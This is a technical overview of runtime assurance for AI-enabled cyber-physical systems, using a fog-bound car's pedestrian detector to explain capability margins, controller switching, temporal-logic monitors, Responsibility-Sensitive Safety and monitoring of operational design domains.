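# Runtime assurance for AI-enabled cyber-physical systems: checking in operation that capabilities still meet requirements

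## What runtime assurance checks, and why testing before use is not enough

Runtime assurance (RTA) means monitoring a system in operation and intervening so that it keeps meeting stated safety requirements. It applies to cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and robots, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. It is most needed when the system contains a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, because engineers cannot fully establish before use that such a component works correctly.

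For example, a car might rely on a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians, and this detector passed its tests. The car then drives into fog at 50 km/h. Nothing has broken and the software hasn't changed since the tests, but the car may now be going too fast because it detects pedestrians much later than it did before the fog.

The *operating context* is the set of conditions, outside and inside the system, that currently affect safety, such as weather, road, traffic and sensor health. A *capability* is what a component or the whole system can reliably do in that context, stated in measurable terms. The detector's capability, for example, could be the distance within which it reliably finds a pedestrian. The *requirement in force* is the level of that capability needed for safety in the current situation, in the same units. Here it is the car's stopping distance, d = vt + v²/2a,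 where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The *margin* is the capability minus the requirement, and a negative margin requires a response.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s².

| Situation | Capability | Requirement in force | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, dry, 50 km/h | 60 m | 23 m | +37 m |
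| Cloud covers the sun, 50 km/h | 60 m | 23 m | +37 m |
| Clear, 50 km/h, after an update installs a weaker detector | 45 m | 23 m | +22 m |
| Clear, 100 km/h | 60 m | 78 m | −18 m |
| Fog, 50 km/h | 18 m | 23 m | −5 m |
| Fog, 30 km/h | 18 m | 10 m | +8 m |

The context, the capability and the requirement can each change while the other two stay the same. A passing cloud changes only the context, so a car that slowed down for every change in the light would gain nothing. The software update lowers the capability even though the road and speed are the same. At 100 km/h on a clear day, the car needs more distance to stop than its detector can cover, even when the detector is working properly, and a fog sensor would never reveal this. Fog changes the context and lowers the capability, while the requirement stays at 23 m. A wet road would raise the requirement as well, because with braking at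 only 4 m/s² (again an illustrative figure) the car needs 31 m to stop from 50 km/h.

### Why passing the tests did not settle the matter

Engineers verify and validate a system before it goes into use. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines verification as determining whether the system meets its requirements, validation as assessing whether it meets its users' needs, and assurance as the justified confidence that results. These definitions work well for a braking circuit or an autopilot with a few modes.

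Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that engineers train a network to detect pedestrians because it is so hard to write down how to recognise a human in an image. The same difficulty leaves them without a sound and complete specification of requirements to verify the network against, and they also lack adequate ways to analyse the finished network. They can score it on a set of test images, and the score is evidence about conditions that resemble those images. If few of the images show fog, the score is weak evidence about performance in fog. Ordinary software also fails under specific conditions, but for a learned component those conditions can be very hard to identify. Schneider and colleagues give the example of traffic signs that an attacker has altered so that a network misreads them.

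The number of possible conditions also limits testing. In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, a 2013 report for the US Air Force, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues argued that software that adapts or has a near-infinite number of states cannot be tested in every state in advance. They listed several aircraft certification problems that they thought engineers could solve only at runtime, including unanticipated interactions with other vehicles and untested system modes. Hobbs and colleagues cite a strict numerical target as well: in commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for roughly 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

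The makers of the car should have tested it in fog, because the results would show how detection distance falls as fog thickens. But the results would not show how dense the fog will be on a given morning, how fast the car will be going or what surface it will be on. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) points out that many variables that are free during development have a definite value once the system is running. The developer has to consider every combination of fog, speed and road, while the car has to deal only with the current one, much of which it can measure.

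Without that measurement, the designer has to assume the worst case everywhere. With the illustrative figures above, a detector with a range of 18 m allows a top speed of 12 m/s (about 43 km/h), so a car designed for that fog could never go faster, even in clear weather. Avoiding this kind of speed limit is a large part of the motivation for Schneider and colleagues, who want runtime checks to improve performance as well as safety.

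Testing before use is still necessary. Clark and colleagues say the benefit of runtime assurance is that it shifts the burden of analysis from the complex component to the runtime mechanism, which is easier to prove correct. That proof still has to be done. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety but is no substitute for having some confidence in the component it guards.

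### Checking, and acting on the check

Runtime assurance is closely related to runtime verification in computer science, which checks a program's execution against a precise specification. An early example, *Runtime Assurance Based On Formal Specifications* (Lee, Kannan and colleagues, 1999), describes a framework with three parts. A filter, which a tool inserts into the program automatically, reports changes in chosen variables. An event recogniser turns those changes into events, and a checker compares the history of events with the formal requirements and alerts a human operator to dangerous conditions. In the paper's railway crossing example, the requirements refer to a train being in the crossing, but the program stores only a number for the train's position, so a short script defines the event as a position below 800.

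An incident over Arizona in May 2016, recounted by Hobbs and colleagues, shows that warning a pilot is not always enough. A student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. The warnings were correct, but the only person who could act on them was unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the jets had carried since the autumn of 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

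Hobbs and colleagues consider this ability to alter an unsafe command the critical feature of RTA. In their formulation, the mechanism takes the system's state x and a desired command u_des and produces the actual command u_act. It must keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. The two commands are identical most of the time.

Runtime verification and runtime assurance (RTA) overlap. In their chapter of the Air Force study, Insup Lee and Oleg Sokolsky, who had both worked on the 1999 framework, counted recovery as part of runtime verification, including a switch to a safe controller. The two can fairly be distinguished by what they are required to do. A runtime verification tool can stop after reporting whether a requirement is met, but an RTA system must also respond when it isn't. In the fog example, logging that the car's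 detector had fallen below its required range would help an investigator but wouldn't protect the pedestrian.

### Switching controllers, and knowing one's own limits

Present-day runtime assurance combines two bodies of work that developed largely separately, one on handing control to something safer and the other on machines that monitor what they can still do.

The term "runtime assurance" is part of the history of switching between controllers, but it did not start there. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, credits the 1999 Pennsylvania paper with introducing the term. The 1999 paper's title supports this, and much the same group had used a similar phrase in the title of an earlier paper, *A Monitoring and Checking Framework for Run-time Correctness Assurance*, by Lee, Ben-Abdallah and colleagues.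 But none of the three parts of the 1999 framework is a controller. Clark and colleagues instead attribute the "original concept" to Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, and date its recognition as a key technology to 2002. This version was for flight control. It predicted when an advanced controller was about to leave a prescribed boundary, early enough to switch safely to a simpler one. The two accounts are compatible if the term dates from 1999 and its current meaning in aviation from a few years later.

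Switching is older than both. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1996), in *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, were already reviewing the Simplex architecture, the best-known design of this kind. The paper addressed how to install new commercial components in a running system when some of them will inevitably contain bugs. Five years later Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, made the general case. He questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes it robust, and proposed a form of forward recovery, in which the system goes on from its present state to a safe one instead of returning to an earlier state. A car, for example, cannot undo the last two seconds of driving. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, summarised the architecture as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem.

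In RTA, the *primary controller* is the high-performing controller that normally runs the system, but it is not trusted for safety. The *fallback controller* is simpler and verified, and a verified *decision module* determines which of the two has command. The primary controller can be a person, as it was over Arizona, or a neural network. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, proposes putting a learned component inside such an arrangement so that any unexpected behaviour that remains does not affect the system's safety. The slides refer to ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft with complex functions. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not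 have to repeat the work each time they change that controller.

In its basic form, the switching approach takes the state x as given, which is doubtful for a car that relies heavily on learned perception. An aircraft about to hit the ground can compare its position and speed with a terrain map, but the car has no map of pedestrians. If the detector is the only source of information about the person ahead and misses her, nothing will trigger the switch, even if the switch itself is flawless.

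*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski et al., 2020) traces research on capability awareness in automated driving back more than three decades. It credits Markus Maurer, a co-author, with the idea that a vehicle needs a model of its own shape, dynamics and capabilities to react responsibly. Later researchers built networks of abilities that informed a central decision module, and then graphs in which each skill depends on others and has a measure of its current quality. The paper contrasts this approach with conventional diagnosis, which checks at single points whether a part works. In fog, every part of a car can work while the car as a whole performs a task less well, and yes-or-no checks on components will miss that change.

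Human drivers used to cover this gap by slowing down when they could see less. At level 3 and above on the automotive industry's automation scale, the driver is allowed to look away from the road, so the vehicle has to monitor its own performance.

Related work comes from safety certification. The computer scientist John Rushby proposed what he called just-in-time certification, which uses contracts stating that a component provides a guarantee as long as listed assumptions hold. The Fraunhofer group has worked for more than ten years on conditional safety certificates, which experts approve in advance and the machine evaluates during operation.

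The two approaches also suit different speeds of response. A tactical decision, such as choosing a slower route or a lower speed, can take seconds, but critical errors need a much faster reaction. Nolte and colleagues therefore want an automated vehicle to adapt its decisions to its remaining capabilities and possibly to have a redundant fallback too. They criticise designs that can only switch between normal and degraded operation. This seems right for the fog case, where an emergency stop would be a crude response to reduced visibility if slowing by 20 km/h restores the margin.

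### One cycle of dynamic risk management

Schneider and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) combine these pieces in an architecture they call dynamic risk management. It follows the MAPE-K loop, a pattern from IBM's research on self-managing computers in which a system monitors, analyses, plans and executes using shared knowledge. The analysis step has one part for capability and one for risk. The nominal function, the ordinary software that plans the route and drives the car, runs alongside the loop. Perception supplies both the loop and the nominal function with information about the surroundings.

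The nominal function can have its own safety rules. For instance, it may keep a minimum distance from other cars, using parameters that the developers fixed in advance. The loop adjusts such parameters to the situation. In the fog, one pass through the loop would go as follows.

1. **Monitor.** The car collects information about the outside world (visibility, the road surface, people near the kerb, perhaps a message from roadside equipment) and about itself (speed, the condition of the camera, the uncertainty of the detector's outputs).
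2. **Assess capability.** From this it estimates what it can still do. In the illustration, reliable detection has shrunk from 60 m to 18 m.
3. **Assess risk.** Treating the car as a black box, a dynamic risk assessment model works out what a failure would lead to here and now. Schneider and colleagues also describe this step as a requirements analysis that happens during operation. On a street with pedestrians at 50 km/h the result is the 23 m needed to stop. On a fenced motorway the same weak detector might be tolerable, and the car could continue where a worst-case design would have halted it.
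4. **Control risk.** The margin is −5 m, so the loop plans a response that restores safety at the least cost in performance. Any speed below about 43 km/h would do on paper. A limit of 30 km/h leaves 8 m in hand, which is prudent given that the 18 m is itself an estimate.
5. **Execute.** The nominal function receives the new limit and goes on driving. The loop begins again, and when the fog lifts it can raise the limit.

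Even in this simple case, the loop has to respond while the margin is shrinking, because waiting for it to reach zero is too late. A car slowing gently, at 2 m/s², takes about a second to get from 50 to 43 km/h, and the margin is still negative for that second.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty in perception can enter both the capability and the risk assessment, so the same fog will count against the car twice unless engineers divide the uncertainty carefully between them. The risk assessment is also harder to trust. Simple capability logic can meet conventional safety standards without much difficulty, but risk assessment may need learned models, and it is an open research question whether engineers can find safety measures for those as effective as the ones for conventional software. Safety therefore still has to depend on a simple, conventionally built last layer of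 defence, and the more sophisticated layers are there to make its use rare. Schneider and colleagues present the whole as a vision and a framework, and work on integrating the parts is only just beginning. Individual parts exist as prototypes or have had years of development, but that is far from evidence that the complete loop keeps a car safe on public roads.

Building such a loop starts with defining requirements that change with the situation, because the risk assessment depends on them, although the first step in operation is monitoring the context. Capability assessment involves estimating how well a learned component is performing now, then working out what that means for the whole system. Risk control compares capability with requirement and chooses a response. A fallback controller, with conditions for switching to it, covers cases where adjusting the nominal function is too slow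 or not enough. How much the finished system can guarantee depends on all these parts, and also on work outside the loop, where engineers test the monitors and the switch and keep the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, valid for as long as the car is in service.

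## Writing requirements that change with the situation

A safety engineer might begin with the requirement "the car must not hit pedestrians". A monitor cannot use this, because the car violates it only at the moment of impact. The engineer needs a condition that fails earlier, while the car can still brake, and that contains only quantities the car can measure or estimate.

### From a hazard to a condition that a monitor can check

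Engineers usually find such conditions through hazard analysis. One form, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe interactions between components, including those in which every component works. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) uses STPA to decide what to monitor, and where, in an automatic emergency braking system. In the paper's simplified simulation model, radar and a camera estimate the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead. The brake controller warns the driver, then brakes in two partial stages and finally brakes fully. It also sends a status signal to the speed controller, which should release the throttle whenever the status is non-zero.

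The analysis started from losses, such as death or injury in a collision, and went on to the hazards that could lead to them, such as an unsafe distance to the object ahead. Gautham and colleagues reworded that hazard as a safety goal that the car must always keep a safe distance. They then looked for control actions that would violate the goal. One is to keep the throttle open while the brakes are on. They found three possible causes of this, and each needs a separate check in a different place. The speed controller may ignore the status signal, the signal may arrive late, or the brake controller may brake without updating it.

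In the first experiment, a fault injected into the status signal made the simulated car brake and accelerate at the same time. After four seconds, the distance ahead had shrunk to 1.9 m, although it should have been at least 2.4 m. A monitor at the brake controller, which checked that the status was non-zero during strong deceleration, detected the fault much earlier. The monitors on the network and at the speed controller detected nothing, because both parts were handling a wrong signal correctly. In the second experiment, extra messages from a simulated attacker delayed the distance data. The network monitor, which measured the interval between packets, detected this first. A monitor at the brake controller detected it later, when the car was not slowing down even though the time to collision was shorter than the stopping time.

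This is good evidence that a monitor's position determines which faults it can catch and how early. The evidence that the analysis finds every fault that matters is weaker, because the injected faults came from the same analysis that produced the monitors.

The 2.4 m minimum was also a single number. Gautham and colleagues point out that braking that is safe in one context can be too late on snow, so a threshold like this has to vary with the context.

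### A threshold that depends on the road

The same steps lead to a requirement for the car with the pedestrian detector.

| Step | Emergency-braking study | Car with the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury in a collision | Death or injury of a pedestrian |
| Hazard | Unsafe distance to the object ahead | Car cannot stop within the distance at which it detects people |
| Safety goal | Always keep a safe distance | Always be able to stop before reaching a pedestrian |
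| Unsafe control action | Braking without updating the status signal | Keeping up speed when detection distance is too short |
| Condition to monitor | During strong deceleration, the status is non-zero | Detection distance is at least the required distance |

The last row needs a number for the required distance R, which is the car's stopping distance plus a buffer b:

R = v·t + v²/(2a) + b

The speed v, delay t and deceleration a are as before. The delay must cover all the time from when a pedestrian comes into range until the brakes take hold, including the time for any extra images the software needs to confirm a detection.

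This example uses illustrative values a little more cautious than the earlier ones: a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), a delay of 1 s and a buffer of 5 m. On a dry road with braking at 6 m/s², R is 15 + 18.8 + 5 = 38.8 m. On a wet road with braking at 3.5 m/s², it is 15 + 32.1 + 5 = 52.1 m. If the detector reliably finds pedestrians within 45 m on both roads, the margin is +6.2 m on the dry road and −7.1 m on the wet one, because the longer braking distance raises the requirement.

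To use the formula, the car needs its speed, which it can measure directly, and the available braking, which it has to infer from the context. The delay depends on the software, so an update that adds a tenth of a second adds 1.5 m to the required distance at this speed. The requirement must also define "reliably" with a number, because a detector that finds nine people in ten at 52 m misses 100 times as many as one that finds 999 in a thousand.

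### Conditions that extend over time

Many requirements cover a period of time. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. Programmers can write such checks by hand, but Schirmer and colleagues prefer formal specification languages, which have built-in ways to express time. Tools can turn a specification into a working monitor and, in some cases, prove in advance how much memory the monitor will use. The time limit is needed to detect a missing event. If the rule were only that a landing command must eventually come, no monitor could report a violation, because the command might still come later.

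Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies such rules to measured quantities like speed and distance. If C is the detector's capability and R the requirement in force, both changing over time, a formula for the detector is

φ = G[0,10] (C − R ≥ 0)

G means "always" and the brackets give a window in seconds, so the capability must meet or exceed the requirement throughout the ten-second window.

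STL can also give a number, the *robustness*, which measures how far the property is from being violated. It is positive when the property holds and negative when it fails. For "always", the robustness is the lowest value in the window, and for "eventually" it is the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. For the formula above, the robustness is the smallest margin in the window. Suppose the 45 m detector passes from a dry road to a damp one (braking at 5 m/s²) and then to a wet one, with margins of +6.2, +2.5 and −7.1 m. The robustness over the first two readings is 2.5 m, and with the third it drops to −7.1 m. The fall from 6.2 to 2.5 m on the damp road is a warning that a yes-or-no monitor would miss.

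Where a formula combines a distance with a reaction time, "and" would take the lower of a number of metres and a number of seconds, which is meaningless until the engineer puts both on a common scale. An engineer could also tolerate short violations so that one bad image does not trigger a response, for instance by requiring the margin to recover within half a second. But at 15 m/s the car covers 7.5 m in that time, which is more than the whole buffer.

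### When no measured variable expresses the requirement

An STL formula needs a quantity to compare with a threshold, and some requirements don't provide one. No sensor on a robot arm directly measures whether the gripper is holding an object. Engineers could train a classifier to detect this, but it would make errors of its own, and each new concept might need another classifier.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained encoder computes from an image, and similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. In embedding temporal logic (ETL), the engineer supplies reference images of a concept. The monitor measures the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding and counts the concept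 as present if that distance is within a threshold. Time operators and robustness work much as in STL. In one example, the references show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four steps the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. By the last step the gripper has grasped the object and the distance exceeds the threshold, so the property "always ungrasped" fails with a robustness of about −0.02.

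How well the monitor works depends on the threshold, and Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to set it with a statistical guarantee. They take recorded runs in which they know when the concept was present. For each run, they note the largest distance at which it was present, and they set the threshold high enough to cover a chosen share of the runs. With 19 runs and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, for example, the threshold is the 18th smallest of these distances. The probability that the monitor detects every occurrence of the concept in a new run is then at least 90%.

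This guarantee holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same conditions, so runs recorded on clear days give no guarantee in fog, when the car most needs the monitor. The guarantee also covers only missed occurrences of the concept. A generous threshold causes some false alarms if the concept is a danger, such as a person on the road, but if the concept is reassuring, such as a clear road, it can make the monitor count an occupied road as clear. Distances between embeddings are also not in metres, so the car cannot subtract a stopping distance from them to get a margin.

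The experimental results are encouraging but limited. In a simulated navigation task, the monitor agreed with the true state in more than 96% of frames, but with the guaranteed threshold it missed about 8% of the frames in which the vehicle was too close to an obstacle. On five real recordings of robot arms, its average F1 score (a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms, where 1 is best) was 0.81. A small vision-language model from 2024, now a weak baseline, averaged 0.39. In a simulated sorting task, the monitor scored only 0.59. ETL looks useful as an extra alarm for conditions that no sensor measures, but a safety requirement should not depend on its encoder alone, because the encoder is itself a learned component.

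### Fixed physical rules

So far the formula has come from one hazard and a few physical quantities. Dynamic risk assessment, the third step of the risk-management loop, has to cover the whole situation. Its methods range from short formulas to probabilistic models.

Time-to-collision, among the simplest measures, is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 m from a stationary obstacle and approaching it at 15 m/s has a time-to-collision of two seconds. The measure gives no warning when one car follows another 2 m behind at the same speed on a motorway, because the gap is not closing.

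Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers that case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It formalises five common-sense rules, among them not to hit anyone from behind and to be careful where visibility is limited. In the simplest case, a car travels at speed v behind another at speed v_f. It needs a gap of at least

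d = v·t + ½·a_acc·t² + (v + a_acc·t)²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f)

Here a_acc is the most the rear car might accelerate during its response time t, a is the least it will brake afterwards, and a_f is the hardest the front car might brake. If the object ahead is stationary and the car does not accelerate during the response time, the formula reduces to v·t + v²/(2a), the detector's requirement without the buffer. If the car in the example might instead accelerate at an illustrative 2 m/s² during the one-second delay, its requirement on a dry road rises from 38.8 to 45.1 m.

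RSS is attractive because it comes with a proof. A car that starts with a safe gap, and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap becomes unsafe, either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument then applies to the rest of the journey. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the subject, describes the aim of the whole approach as breaking safety down into checkable conditions and proving that no collisions occur if they are met.

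The proof applies only if the front car brakes no harder than a_f. If engineers set a_f extremely high to be safe, the car behind must treat the front car as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values for the parameters, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail even with correct values. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. In an illustrative case that ignores response time, the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 9 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Both need 50 m to stop, so the formula requires no gap, yet the rear car would hit the front one long before either had stopped. The rear car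 actually needs a gap of 10 m. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula for such cases.

They were more concerned about the inputs. Brakes fade as they heat up, a downhill slope reduces braking, and one car's tyres may be on a cleared track while the next car's are on ice. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculated safe gaps from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each could brake. If a car always assumed the worst case, it would keep a gap too large to be practical on a summer day.

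One proposal is to divide the *operational design domain* (ODD), the operating conditions the system was designed and approved for, into many small regions with limits on each parameter. In the running example, one region might guarantee braking of at least 6 m/s² and another at least 3.5 m/s², and the required distances would be 38.8 m and 52.1 m. The proof holds inside each region, and the uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one. Dividing a region is worthwhile only if the car can tell the parts apart and the difference lets it drive noticeably better. Developers could begin with a few very cautious regions, such as ones limited to speeds below 20 km/h, and add faster ones as they validate them.

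### Requirements that use knowledge of the situation

Choosing a region can involve expectations as well as measurements. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car should prepare for ice before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if no sensor has detected any. Likewise, the car should prepare for a child when a ball rolls into the street. Suppose, for illustration, that a child is about to run out in one of every thousand comparable moments, and that a ball appears first in half of those cases but in only one in a thousand of the others. The ball then raises the probability of a child from one in a thousand to about one in three. Time-to-collision and the RSS distance between cars would not change, because nobody is on the road yet.

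Reich and Trapp's (2020) *SINADRA* (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) bases risk assessment on this kind of reasoning. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link carries conditional probabilities. The network takes in features of the situation, such as the road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and how road users interact, and outputs a risk rating for the car's planned behaviour. In a later paper, Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) contrast SINADRA with methods that predict other road users' behaviour only from their observed motion.

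Schneider and colleagues, whose institute developed SINADRA further, consider time-to-collision and RSS insufficient for human-like risk assessment because both leave out knowledge about interactions. They also note that human drivers often break the RSS rules in ordinary traffic, so a car that always follows the rules may drive too cautiously. Their loop could adjust the RSS parameters, among others.

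The case for lowering requirements is clearest in aviation. Schirmer and colleagues describe a drone that fails and falls to the ground once every thousand hours. The drone is unsafe as an aircraft, but flying it over unpopulated land may still be acceptable.

A risk model can also draw on the original hazard analysis. *ReSonAte* (2021) describes a framework that starts from bow-tie diagrams, which engineers draw during design to connect threats, safeguards and consequences. During operation, the framework combines these diagrams with the current state to estimate the likelihood of an accident. In a driving simulator, the estimates correlated strongly with collisions. But the probabilities in the model can come from simulation too, so this result is weak evidence about real roads. The estimates do not yet allow for uncertainty about the car's state.

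### When the requirement itself is wrong

A model can compute the wrong requirement, which can make an unsafe system appear safe. Suppose the car with the 45 m detector is on the wet road but uses the braking value for a dry one. It computes a requirement of 38.8 m and a margin of 6.2 m, but the true margin is −7.1 m. The estimate of the detector's capability and the subtraction are both correct, so no later step in the loop will reveal the error.

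This objection applies to both fixed rules and risk models, but errors in risk models are harder to find. The RSS formula has few parameters, and engineers can test each against measured braking distances. A Bayesian network may contain hundreds of probabilities, many of them for rare events, and an error in one may show up only when a child runs into the road without chasing a ball. Errors that lower the requirement are more serious than those that raise it, because they can remove the alarm entirely instead of just slowing the car.

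It therefore makes sense to let the risk model freely raise the requirement above a minimum set by a physical formula with cautious parameters. The car should lower that minimum only under conditions that engineers have justified in advance and that it can confirm, such as a fence that keeps pedestrians off the road. This gives up some of the performance expected from dynamic risk assessment, but it fits the layered design of Schneider and colleagues. The minimum needs testing too, since Koopman and colleagues found a case missing from a formula that came with a proof.

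## Monitoring the operating context

To avoid mistaking a wet road for a dry one, the car has to monitor its operating context. This means answering three separate questions:

- Is the car inside its operational design domain (ODD)?
- Which situation within the ODD applies, such as a wet street or a dry one?
- Does the camera image resemble the images on which engineers trained and tested the detector?

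A system can be inside its operational design domain (ODD) and still receive inputs unlike its training data. For example, if a car's ODD permits light fog, the car is inside its ODD when it drives in light fog, but the images will differ from the training data if engineers trained its detector only on clear days.

### Turning an ODD into signals

An ODD may begin as a phrase like "city streets in reasonable weather", which is too vague to check with sensors. Engineers need a list of attributes with a permitted range for each. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a taxonomy for such lists, which divides attributes into scenery (such as the type of road, its surface and its junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain, snow, wind, airborne particles and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). An annex adds the vehicle's internal condition, which would include the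 state of its camera.

The standard calls for objective boundaries, such as "visibility of at least 50 m" rather than "no thick fog". It does not cover requirements for monitoring the attributes, so whoever builds the monitor has to decide where each value comes from, how often it must arrive and what to report when it doesn't. The choices below, for the car with the pedestrian detector, are illustrative.

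| Attribute | Permitted range | Source | New value at least every | If the value is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Mapped city streets | Satellite position and map | 1 s | Use wheel sensors and map for a few seconds, then report "unknown" |
| Visibility | 50 m or more | Fog sensor | 1 s | Report "unknown" |
| Road surface | Dry or wet, no ice | Rain sensor, wheel slip, temperature | 1 s | Assume wet if it is too warm for ice, otherwise report "unknown" |
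| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Wheel sensors | 0.02 s | Report "unknown" |
| Camera condition | Clean and in focus | Checks on the image | Every image | Report "unknown" |

If the car can rule out every forbidden value of an attribute, it can assume the worst permitted one. On a warm day the road may be wet but not icy, so the car assumes a wet road. If the car cannot rule out a forbidden value, it cannot confirm that it is inside its ODD, and it should respond as if it were outside. A monitor that can only report "inside" or "outside" cannot report this uncertainty.

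*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates a readable ODD into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then compares the ODD with the current conditions. In the paper's parking example, the ODD requires the parking area to be longer than 12 m and on a curve, and it excludes spaces that have a puddle or snow on them and are also on the shoulder or partly in the lane. The current space is in a 13 m area on a curve, but it is snowy and on the shoulder, so the solver correctly finds it outside the ODD. If a value is missing, a check like this can easily treat it as acceptable.

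If the road-surface reading is missing, the solver searches for any value that would satisfy the operational design domain (ODD). A dry surface would, so the solver reports a match. A safe check must instead test whether any possible value of the missing attribute would put the car outside the ODD.

Sometimes the ODD itself has a gap. If it never mentions smoke, a car driving through smoke is formally inside the ODD. ISO accepts that no ODD will list everything a vehicle may meet. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that such gaps require additional assumptions, so engineers should write down whether the ODD permits conditions it doesn't mention.

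Values that do arrive can be wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. A temperature of 30 °F is just below freezing, but 30 is also a plausible reading in Celsius, so a range check would accept it and the car would rule out ice. A sensor stuck on its last value would pass the same check. Schirmer and colleagues therefore check the range and frequency of each sensor's readings and also compare different kinds of sensors with each other. Each value should also include the time it was measured, because a message can arrive promptly but contain old data.

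### An ODD monitor in flight

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an operational design domain (ODD) monitor that the team built at the German Aerospace Center. The monitor safeguards a neural network designed to detect people on an air taxi's landing site. The flight tests used a drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people.

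The planned operation allowed heights up to 100 m and speeds up to 15 m/s, but the network's ODD covered only heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10° of straight down and positions over the airfield. Each of these conditions affects the image. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, and the image may blur at higher speeds. A tilted camera shows people from a different angle, and the background beyond the airfield includes trees, streets and cars. The team based the limits on the available training data and engineering judgement.

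Some attributes needed more than one source. To find the drone's height above the ground, the monitor took its satellite altitude and subtracted the ground elevation given by a stored terrain map. It also reported whether the drone was inside, close to the edge of, or outside each of four overlapping zones. A second monitor examined the camera images. A safety switch accepted the network's detections as trustworthy only if neither monitor had found a problem.

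Over twelve flights, the team deliberately went outside the limits. The drone flew at 10 m and 80 m, at 15 m/s, with the camera tilted by 45°, and with three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The zone monitor tracked the mission correctly, and Torens and colleagues conclude that ODD monitoring can support both performance and safety. The evidence is modest because it comes from tests with mannequins at one airfield, mostly with one flight per violation. The team also left out the independent hardware for the network and monitor that certification would require.

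### Choosing the situation within the ODD

Inside the ODD, the car still has to determine which region's limits apply. If it is unsure, it should apply the strictest requirement among the situations it has not ruled out. In the earlier example, the car needed 38.8 m on a dry road and 52.1 m on a wet one, and the detector's range was 45 m. Suppose the sensors indicate an 80% probability that the road is dry. Weighting the two requirements by probability gives 41.5 m and a margin of +3.5 m, but if the road is wet, the margin is actually −7.1 m.

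Engineers have to decide how improbable a situation must be before the car may rule it out, and this threshold affects safety as directly as the braking distance does. It also makes sense for the car to switch to the wet-road limits at the first credible sign of water but return to the dry-road limits only after steady evidence that the road is dry, so that it doesn't keep changing speed as it passes under trees.

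Engineers can also define the regions by where the detector works. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a training dataset to learn human-readable conditions under which an object detector is reliable. Such regions suit the detector better than ones based on weather categories, but an update to the detector may shift them. Wrong labels would also distort any performance estimates for individual regions.

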